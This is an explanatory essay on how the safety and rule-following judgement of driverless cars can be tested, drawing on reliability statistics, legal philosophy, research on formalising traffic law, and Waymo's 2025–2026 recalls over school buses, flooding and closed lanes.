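For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability that software will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer gives the software a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving another million. Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the software will probably last a million must essentially have believed that before testing.

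Engineers can use the same arithmetic to carry evidence from one version to the next by counting only part of the old record. Suppose the old version had two serious crashes in 100 million miles, and engineers judge the new one similar enough to count 30 percent of that record, or 0.6 crashes in 30 million miles. If the new version then drives 10 million miles without a serious crash, the combined estimate is 0.6 crashes in 40 million miles, or 1.5 per 100 million. The 10 million new miles alone would rule out only rates above 30 per 100 million.

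The result depends on the 30 percent figure, which the mileage doesn't determine. Engineers may be justified in counting most of the old record after a small change to how the car pulls into a parking space, but very little of it after adding a new camera and retraining the detector. They have to argue for the figure from what they know about the change, and comparing both versions on the same simulated scenarios can help.

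*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends this general approach as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's. Developers know more about a car than its mileage when they put it on the road, so it makes sense to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. But that confidence needs a basis, and a good track record in development provides less of one than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave about an 8 percent chance that the next project will not succeed. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong.

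### Making rare events common

Simulation can shorten testing because computers can run many tests at once and faster than real time. With 10,000 computers each running ten times faster than reality, three billion hours of testing would take about three and a half years. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing could work for a system that handles one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity to do so, so its tests can be sped up much less.

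Most of those simulated hours would also be dull, since the car would follow its lane and nothing would happen. Engineers can save nearly all of them with importance sampling, a method that makes dangerous events common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and Q(x) the probability with which the simulator produces it. After N runs, the estimated failure rate is

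p̂ = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the software fails in run i and 0 if it passes. Each failure counts less the more the simulator has exaggerated its frequency.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply once in 100,000 real trips, and the software fails in 2 percent of such cases. The engineers make the cut-in happen in 10 percent of simulated trips. In 10,000 runs they see about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 failures. They weight each failure by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. The estimated failure rate is therefore 20 × 0.0001/10,000, or 2 failures in 10 million trips. To see 20 failures at the real frequency, they would have to simulate about 100 million trips.

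The formula requires a value for P(x), which the simulator can't supply. If real drivers cut in five times as often as the engineers assumed, the true rate is 10 failures in 10 million trips and the estimate is five times too low. More runs reduce only the random error, from around 22 percent with 10,000 runs to about 2 percent with a million. Only observation of real traffic can correct the wrong assumption. Ordinary cars with cameras can count cut-ins, so the engineers don't need driverless cars for this, although other drivers may cut in more often on a car they know to be cautious.

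The 2 percent may be wrong as well, if the simulator misrepresents what happens during a cut-in.

Even if the software passed all 9,000 runs without a cut-in, the rule of three would show only that it fails in fewer than about one in 3,000 ordinary trips. That limit is more than a thousand times higher than the failure rate the engineers calculated for cut-ins. Their estimate of 2 in 10 million applies to the whole trip only if cut-ins are the only danger. Importance sampling gives precise estimates for the dangers that engineers choose to exaggerate, but hardly any information about the rest.

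The best-known application to driving is by Shuo Feng and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when those moves mattered most, and corrected for the exaggeration as above. They also drove a real car on test tracks among such virtual drivers. They reported that the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. The method reduces the number of runs needed, but the accuracy of the final rate still depends on a model of how people drive, which the researchers built from recorded traffic.

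In 2025, a test programme at the University of Michigan's Mcity track applied a similar approach to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. The system passed 6 of 14 set scenarios and had an estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles in simulated natural traffic, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At about one crash every 330 miles, testers could have learned that the system was unready without accelerated testing. The method matters most for good systems, which have few real crashes to check it against.

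Some newer work aims to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses a language model on a laptop to invent unusual test scenarios from a description of the system and its surroundings. A second model criticises each scenario and a simulator runs it. The first model then writes variations on the scenarios that caused problems or tries something new. This can find failures that random sampling would take very long to reach. Engineers can investigate these failures, but they can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how often an invented scenario occurs on the road and so there is no P(x) to put into the formula.

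### Complete with respect to what?

Developers sometimes report the share of a set of scenarios they have tested instead of the number of miles. For some software, a finite set of tests can be complete. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) defines a test suite as complete if, given certain hypotheses, every correct program passes all the tests and every faulty program fails at least one.

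The controller of a driverless freight train, for example, receives position readings, speed limits and an obstacle signal, and decides whether to accelerate, coast or brake. A train can be in infinitely many positions, but the controller should treat most neighbouring positions alike. The tester therefore groups the inputs into classes and describes the correct behaviour as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The tester then generates sequences of input classes that would expose any wrong state or wrong move between states, and picks one concrete value from each class. These tests are guaranteed to find every such error if the program has no more internal states than the tester assumed and contains only certain kinds of error in its conditions and outputs. Engineers with access to the source code can check both assumptions.

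In this model the obstacle signal is either 0 or 1. A complete test suite can prove that the train brakes whenever the signal is 1, but not that the sensor will send a 1 when a tree lies across the track. Eder and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they propose further tests of the whole train, some with the original equipment in its real surroundings.

No finite model of this kind exists for everything that can happen on a street. Developers usually start from the operational design domain (ODD) and list combinations of road layout, weather and other road users. Even ten features with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations, and the list may still omit features that matter. Hodge and colleagues note that a description of the ODD may not capture every possible scenario. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards in systems that work as designed, therefore separates known unsafe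 scenarios from unknown ones. It requires developers to look for both, but they can claim 100 percent coverage only of the known ones.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

It may seem impossible to measure how much is missing from a list, but statisticians have a way to estimate it. The Good–Turing method, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If N observations include n₁ such kinds, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

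n₁ / N

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events and sorts them into kinds, and 300 kinds have occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then about 3 percent, because each of those 300 events would have been of a new kind if it had happened last, and any of the 10,000 could have happened last.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events. The formula predicts more new kinds of event when the categories are finer, for example when a mattress on the road and a sofa on the road count as two kinds instead of one. The estimate covers how often new kinds of event will occur, not how dangerous they will be, and it applies only to places and seasons like those in the record.

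Koopman has argued since 2018 that new kinds of event may keep coming almost indefinitely. His concern is a heavy tail, in which a large share of all surprises are events that are each extremely rare. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. There could be 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. With a heavy tail, there could instead be 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles.

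Developers now drive 100 million miles in each world and fix every problem they meet. In the first world, they will almost certainly have met all ten kinds of surprise and removed the danger. In the second, they will have met about 100 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing them removes only 0.1 percent of the danger, so the car still meets a surprise about once in a million miles. Developers can use Good–Turing to distinguish the two worlds, because almost none of the kinds they met in the first will have occurred exactly once, while almost every kind they met in the second will have.

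How far this applies to real driving is unsettled. One reply is that the overall rate of serious crashes matters more than the number of kinds of rare event. Waymo's cars had roughly three serious crashes in 271 million miles, and that record covers whatever rare events they met, however many kinds there were. It implies, with 95 percent confidence, an average rate of at most about 3 serious crashes per 100 million miles, against about 21 for the human benchmark. So even if rare events form a heavy tail, that fleet has done much better than human drivers on those streets. A heavy tail may still slow further progress, and nobody can extend this upper limit to snow or motorways without driving there.

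Another reply is that developers don't have to fix surprises one at a time. Software that avoids any large object in its path can avoid a sofa without having encountered one before. A car can also slow down and stop for anything it doesn't recognise, which would make many surprises harmless without developers having to list them. But stopping is the wrong response if the car is on a level crossing or in the path of a fire engine.

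## Can judging when a specification applies be specified and tested?

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a broken-down van on a two-lane road with a solid line down the middle. Its specification forbids crossing the line, so it waits for a tow truck. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round. The software has followed its rule correctly, and the rule is good on most roads, but it is the wrong one to follow here. Applicability is the question of whether a specification is the right one to follow in a particular situation.

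Engineers can add an exception to a rule. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system that does this in layers. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception layer permits crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle if the car does so cautiously.

The software still has to recognise a stalled vehicle. Suppose the engineers write that a vehicle is stalled if it has not moved for two minutes and its brake lights are off. Workers have closed one lane of a road and put up temporary traffic lights, and a van at the back of the queue satisfies both conditions because its driver has switched off the engine. The autonomous car behind it pulls out, passes the queue and meets oncoming traffic head-on. The engineers could add that a vehicle in a queue never counts as stalled, but the car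 would then stay behind a van that broke down while queueing.

### The regress argument

An old philosophical argument suggests that no number of such repairs will be enough. Applied to specifications, it runs as follows:

1. A specification secures its requirement only if certain domain assumptions hold.
2. The specification does not itself settle whether those assumptions hold in the situation at hand.
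3. A rule that settles this is a further specification, with domain assumptions of its own.
4. So no finite specification settles its own application in every situation.

The definition of a stalled vehicle illustrates the third premise. It was meant to settle whether the line rule applied, but it relied on the assumption that only stalled vehicles stand still for two minutes with their brake lights off. If engineers write ten layers of rules, each checking the assumptions of the one below, nothing checks the assumptions of the tenth. They could make the rules check one another in a circle, but a false assumption shared by all of them would still go unnoticed. Writing the conditions into the original rule does not help either, because the software still needs a way to decide whether each condition is met.

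Immanuel Kant argued similarly in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that logic could not supply rules for judgement, the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule, because applying those rules would take judgement again. He thought people could practise judgement but not be taught it. A doctor may know many excellent rules and still misapply them because he lacks either this talent or practice on real cases.

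Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who learns to count up in twos. After 1000 he writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and believes he is carrying on as before. The teacher can explain the rule with a second rule, but the pupil may misunderstand that one too. Wittgenstein argued that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, which people show in what they do from case to case. On this view, training and shared practice end the regress of rules explaining rules.

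Judges regularly have to decide whether a rule applies to a case. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a law against taking a vehicle into a public park. The law plainly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. A judge can't decide a case in the penumbra by deduction, because "logic is silent on how to classify particulars". The judge has to consider the rule's purpose and take responsibility for the decision.

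Hart also described how a bad judge avoids this choice. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (it travels on land, carries a person and propels itself) and treats them as the definition in every context. Such a judge would have to ban an electric toy car and let bicycles in. The engineers did much the same when they defined a stalled vehicle by its brake lights and two minutes without moving. They had more excuse, because they had to choose the features before the case arose, while the judge can reconsider with the toy car in front of him.

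Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, thought that even the core was uncertain. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that, for Fuller, the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. His example was a military truck in perfect working order, set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but in Schauer's account, Fuller argued that nobody could know whether the rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose.

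The broken-down van resembles Fuller's truck more than Hart's toy car. The line is clearly solid and the car would clearly cross it, but it is unclear whether the rule should apply in this case, so more precise definitions of "line" and "cross" would not help.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument does not show that machines can't judge. People also have finite brains and know a finite number of rules, so if the argument ruled out judgement in machines, it would rule out judgement in people too. Something other than a further rule must end the regress in people, and none of the premises prevents a machine from having an equivalent.

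A computer runs a program without having to interpret it, so a car whose program is nothing but rules will still do something in every situation. The argument implies only that the rules don't guarantee the car will do the right thing.

In a narrow domain, engineers can often make an assumption true instead of writing a rule to check it. If a railway company fences its track, its trains' software rarely has to determine whether an object ahead is a cow. Someone must still inspect the fence, so the regress has not ended in principle, but that task is much easier. Even in wider domains, most cases may be easy to judge. According to teaching material from Pomona College, Hart replied to legal sceptics that a law can have some unclear applications without being unclear in general.

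A system may also learn from examples when a specification applies, without being given a rule for deciding. After training on enough recorded drives, a neural network might go round broken-down vans and wait behind queueing ones, although nobody has defined the difference. This resembles Kant's view that the great use of examples is to sharpen judgement. The regress returns when developers have to justify relying on the network. They must assume that new situations resemble the training data in the ways that matter, and D'Amour and colleagues showed experimentally that networks with equal scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

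Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote about the moonrise at Thule, doubts that such a network would be judging at all. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (Smith, 2019) contrasts judgement with reckoning, his term for the calculation at which AI systems excel. The University of Toronto, where he was a professor, describes judgement in his sense as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith recommends leaving reckoning to machines while people strengthen their own commitment to judgement.

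If judgement requires ethical commitment, no driving test could show that a car has judgement, because a car without any commitment could make the same manoeuvres. Road safety depends on the manoeuvres, so an engineer can accept Smith's distinction and still ask how often the car goes round the van when it should. Smith's worry still matters in practice, because a system that isn't answerable to the world may keep using its categories after they have stopped fitting. Engineers would have to measure how often that happens, and the rate may differ between the systems of 2019 and later ones.

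People are not a perfect standard either. In his 1985 paper, Smith accepted that all human thinking is partial, like all computation. Human drivers sometimes pull out around a stationary vehicle without considering why it has stopped. A machine that misjudges some cases may still misjudge fewer than people do.

### Writing traffic law as logic

Traffic law is a promising area for specifying when rules apply, because drivers have to coordinate quickly and need clear rules. Dutch law even states that temporary signs outrank permanent ones and that a police officer's instructions outrank both. But Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, which creates an unwritten exception to all the detailed rules. The yellow-light rule also requires judgment, because a driver must stop unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible.

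To make such rules checkable, researchers usually translate them into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program can then check whether a planned path obeys the formula. Some versions also measure how far the path is from the limit between obeying and breaking the rule. If the required gap to the car in front is 50 metres, a gap of 56 metres scores +6 and one of 45 metres scores −5.

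Where the law is vague, researchers have to choose specific numbers. German law requires a "sufficient distance", and Manas and colleagues describe a project that worked with legal experts to turn this into a formula. The project drew on court decisions and a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Another project allowed cars to exceed the speed limit by 5 percent, to match how police enforce it.

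The same thing happens with exceptions. German drivers must not brake abruptly without reason. *SanDRA* (2025), which combines a language model with formal safety checks, counts abrupt braking as justified whenever the car carries out a fail-safe action. A computer can check this easily, but the definition also covers an emergency stop made because the car's software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle.

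*FixDrive* (2025) uses a small programming language in which each rule includes an explicit description of when it applies. A rule can have a trigger that starts it, conditions that must be true, actions, and an exit that ends it. One rule sets a planning speed of 30 km/h inside a junction if the light ahead is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres. An engineer can easily see when a rule is supposed to apply, but its conditions can refer only to things that the car's software already represents.

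These projects cover parts of the traffic code and often leave the hardest part until last. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) writes road rules, including some exceptions, in a restricted form of English that a computer can run as logic. It leaves for future work what a car should do in situations where a human driver might decide to break a rule.

### Ranking the rules

At the driverless-car company nuTonomy, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a method that ranks rules instead of listing exceptions (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). A car may break a lower-ranked rule to obey a higher-ranked one, so it can cross a double solid line to avoid a collision.

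Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns a number to a possible course of events. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. A speed-limit rule might return the time spent above the limit, so that a car forced to speed does so as briefly as possible. Course of events x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

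One of their examples is close to the case of the van. A car meets an obstacle and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: cross the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: cross the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Avoiding blockage ranks highest, and keeping the path short ranks lowest. Path a therefore comes last, and c beats d because it is shorter. Paths b and c can't be compared until someone ranks lane-keeping against clearance. The car squeezes past if lane-keeping ranks higher, and crosses the boundary if clearance does. Censi and colleagues allow such gaps on purpose so that designers can settle details. They think the priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public discussion.

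This rulebook gets the car past the broken-down van without an exception. But the van in the queue also blocks the road, so the same ranking sends the car past the queue. Even with a rule against collisions at the top, the car would set off as long as it expected no oncoming vehicle. The measure of blockage is the same for both vans, so to distinguish them the designers would again have to define what counts as a queue.

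A full ranking is also rigid. If the rule against being blocked ranks above the rule against crossing the line, no amount of driving on the wrong side can outweigh being blocked. Designers can give two rules equal rank and add their scores, but then they have to choose the weights.

A rulebook does make such choices visible. In another example, the car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, so the car hits the object. People may well disagree with that ranking, but they can find it and argue about it, which is much harder with a neural network.

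### Language models and exceptions

Translating a whole traffic code by hand takes a long time, and the law keeps changing, so researchers have turned to language models. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that one method based on GPT-4 translated traffic rules into temporal logic with 72.91 percent accuracy. At that accuracy, an expert would have to check every formula. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

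In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and defined 227 labels for driving situations, such as "T-intersection". In their scheme, a provision applies if the situation has every label it requires.

The language model's first task was to work out which labels each provision requires. Without extra training, it found 96 percent of the correct labels, but only 19 percent of the labels it chose were correct. It tended to add labels for things that often occur with those in the text. For example, it often added "intersection" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights but did not specify an intersection. The researchers then trained a short string of numbers for each label, which they fed to the model along with the text. After this training, 76 percent of the labels it chose were correct, and it still found 95 percent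 of the correct labels.

In the second task, the model had to state what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of labels, taken from 5,897 traffic scenarios. Jian and colleagues scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with answers the team had written. Their method scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while no other method they tried scored above 0.39. This is a large improvement, but word overlap is a crude measure of legal accuracy, because instructions with opposite meanings, such as "stop before the line" and "stop beyond the line", can share most of their words.

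Jian and colleagues also used their method to monitor 20 automated driving systems from research institutions, on real roads with virtual traffic. Eighty-five percent of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the figures are not rates for ordinary driving. They do suggest many systems have trouble following even the written rules.

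The method can find an exception only if the law contains one. Jian and colleagues write that future systems should have more flexible ways to apply constraints when safety might justify breaking a rule.

*LeAD* (2025) used a language model as a more flexible approach in a case much like that of the van. In a simulation with a disabled vehicle in the car's lane and sudden oncoming traffic, the usual planning software stopped the car and could not get it moving again. The language model then proposed a lane change based on the traffic regulations and the available space. This sample case shows that a language model can find a way round an obstacle, but a single case can't show how often the model would also pull out past a queue.

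Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules or misread exceptions. They describe a safer alternative in which legal experts write the rules in restricted English and a program converts them into logic. This makes the conversion reliable, but the experts have to foresee the exceptions.

### What would a test of judgement measure?

Counting traffic violations is not enough, because a car that waited behind the broken-down van all day would get a perfect score. Manas and colleagues give the similar example of a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop. It might wait indefinitely, because human drivers expect some assertiveness, but edging forward too early can itself be a violation.

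Testers could instead use pairs of scenarios that differ in one relevant fact. For example, the car passes a pair only if it goes round a van that has broken down and waits behind one that is queueing at temporary lights. A car that always waits or always overtakes fails every pair, and one that chooses at random passes a quarter of them. The testers have to vary everything else, because if only the broken-down vans have their hazard lights on, a car can pass every pair by reacting to the lights. It would then overtake a queueing van whose driver has switched them on to warn traffic behind.

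Someone also has to supply the right answers. United Nations guidelines compare automated vehicles with a model of a "competent and careful" driver in events such as another car cutting in. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) points out that these cases are ethically simple because everyone benefits if the car avoids a crash. In harder cases, researchers have relied on experts. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a test in which experts interpreted the simulated results of software that applied the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia.

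Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, 12 of them academics, about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty and the passenger has an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about the traffic rule, and discussed trade-offs with efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. The researchers used the interviews to develop a framework that lets a car depart from the law when obeying it strictly would undermine important values. This guidance is useful to designers, but a tester needs to know whether the car should have passed the cyclist in this particular case.

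Experts may disagree because they picture the scene differently. If one imagines a clear view for 300 metres and another a bend just ahead, a more detailed scenario would resolve the disagreement. More detail would not help if they disagree about how much risk a shorter journey justifies.

Suppose 11 of 18 experts would overtake and 7 would wait, and that every scenario in the test splits them 11 to 7. If the majority answer counts as correct, the average expert scores 61 percent, and a car can outscore the experts by predicting how they will vote. Testers could keep only the scenarios on which nearly everyone agrees, but this would remove most of Hart's penumbra. When deciding whether to release a car, it is probably better to accept any answer that a substantial minority of experts would defend, and to fail the car for answers that almost none would. This test catches gross misjudgements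 but can't distinguish good judgement from tolerable judgement. Choosing the experts and the cut-off is still a policy decision, and somebody has to take responsibility for it in the way Hart described.

Software with a perfect score may still fail in situations that nobody thought to include, which is where judgement matters most. The rule of three doesn't cover these situations because it applies only to cases drawn in the same way as those in the test. Testers can approximate them by keeping whole kinds of exception secret from the developers. If a car handles 20 secret kinds without a mistake, its failure rate on kinds like these is below about 14 percent with 95 percent confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Running each kind in a thousand variations of weather and speed would not lower that limit. This method still covers only kinds that the testers can imagine, and once developers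 have seen them, the next test needs new ones.

People get a driving licence after a much shorter test. Examiners don't need to test whether a candidate knows what a queue is, because they can assume the candidate has spent years among other people, but they can't assume this of software. The language model that Jian and colleagues used did well on textbook-style questions from driving-licence exams before any extra training, but it scored 0.23 and 0.15 when it had to work out the duties and prohibitions in their traffic scenarios.

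## What happens when driverless cars apply a rule in the wrong situation?

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses, as the law requires, and then drove past them while the buses' red lights were still flashing. The software had a rule about school buses and another about keeping out of other vehicles' way, and it wrongly followed the second. Waymo and two federal agencies have published enough documents for outsiders to follow much of what happened.

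### Why the cars moved off

American school buses have red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm. When the lights flash and the arm is out, other drivers must stop and stay stopped, often in both directions, because children may be about to cross the road.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, steered briefly right to miss the bus's front corner, then turned left across the front of the bus and drove away down its other side. It passed close to the students and went past the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them.

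By October, Waymo's engineers were looking into a rise in such events. The company gives its explanation in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and it amounts to this sequence:

1. The car stops, or slows to stop, for the school bus.
2. A separate feature checks whether the car is in the way of a "priority vehicle", a group that includes public buses and school buses.
3. The software calculates, wrongly, that the car may be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
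4. The car moves off to clear the way, although the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

The feature that made cars clear the way had been in the software for some time without causing trouble. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions triggered the feature in encounters where it should have stayed inactive.

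Each rule makes sense by itself. A car blocking a city bus should move out of the way. But a school bus with its red lights flashing isn't trying to leave, so a car waiting for it isn't holding it up. In the kind of rulebook Censi and colleagues proposed, designers would rank staying still for a flashing school bus above making way for other vehicles. Waymo's fix did roughly that, so the software no longer puts clearing the way ahead of waiting. A correct ranking makes the bad prediction harmless at a school bus, but Waymo doesn't explain whether it also corrected the prediction.

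The failure was rare per mile. Waymo knew of 12 tickets for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA puts the fleet's driving at the time at two million miles a week, which works out to about one ticket per 1.2 million miles. Police don't ticket every violation, so the number of violations was higher. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district in Texas had documented by 24 November.

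### The fix, and the incidents after it

Waymo decided on 30 October to correct the software without waiting for its next regular release, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The Austin district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo would do so, had a fix, and planned a recall. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and a software recall does not always require taking the car to a garage.

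Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company maintained that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The violations continued. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service whose staff give driverless cars information or advice from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car went by, an agent in Michigan answered "No",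 and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. Another car followed it, and there was no crash.

The January incident had a different cause from the problem behind the recall. A remote agent gave the software incorrect information and the software acted on it, whereas in the autumn the software had moved the car because it gave the wrong rule priority. The November fix changed how the car responds to priority vehicles, not what happens when a remote agent makes a mistake, so it could have worked exactly as Waymo specified and still not have prevented this incident.

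NTSB investigators issued this preliminary account in March without giving a probable cause or describing what the agent could see. It isn't clear whether the camera view was poor, whether the agent misread it, or whether seeing other cars pass the bus influenced the agent. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were not Waymo's, so local drivers were not a good example to follow. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January.

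On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency wrote that "a majority" of the school bus incidents in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The total number of incidents is withheld from the public version of the filing.

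NHTSA has opened a query, which is not a finding, to learn whether the remedy was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo claims that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

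A "majority" of incidents occurring after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. If the later incidents were spread over the four months to March, more than half of the total could have come after the fix even if the monthly rate had fallen by almost half. NHTSA's count also wasn't limited to incidents caused by the recalled defect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defined the behaviour under investigation to include passing a bus at any time while the stop arm is out, whatever the cause, so the January incident would count.

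However, Austin's published counts rose only from 19 in late November to 23 in late January. Unless many of the first 19 happened in the week after the fix, NHTSA must have found many later incidents outside Austin or after January. A fall of almost half would also be a poor result for a fix its maker had called sufficient.

Waymo's record since March is more encouraging because it covers several months of term time. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it and someone is willing to issue one. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Investigators could use those numbers to compare the share of encounters that went wrong before and after the fix. That would be much better evidence of whether the fix worked than citations or a count of incidents.

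### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. The company paused its service that evening, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025).

California law requires drivers to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop. Waymo said in a blog post that week that its cars follow this rule and had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that Saturday. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

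Asking an agent for confirmation is a sensible rule when one traffic light has failed, but in a blackout hundreds of cars meet dark lights at about the same time. In an invented example, if 800 cars each send a request and 40 agents take 30 seconds per request, the last car waits ten minutes, and every waiting car makes the traffic worse. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, gives unconfirmed figures: people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes.

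Waymo promised software updates that would let its cars cross junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and more work with first responders. Only another outage on that scale would show whether the updates work. They also involve a trade-off, because a car that requests human help less often will act on more of its own mistakes.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to water too deep to cross. It detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects that a lane may be impassable. Waymo mentions no remote agent in this incident, so the software apparently decided alone.

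Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle. Waymo doesn't say why the software slowed instead of stopping, but it may be because stopping suddenly on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision.

The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads where and when flooding was more likely. This interim fix narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but did not change how the car assessed water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and required it to file a description.

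Later that month, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to Waymo cars driving into flooded areas. The interim limits were evidently not enough to keep service running in those cities during bad weather.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of planned closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes.

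Drivers are required to stay out of closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Moving away from a hazard is normally right, but not if the only way to do so is to enter a lane full of workers and machinery.

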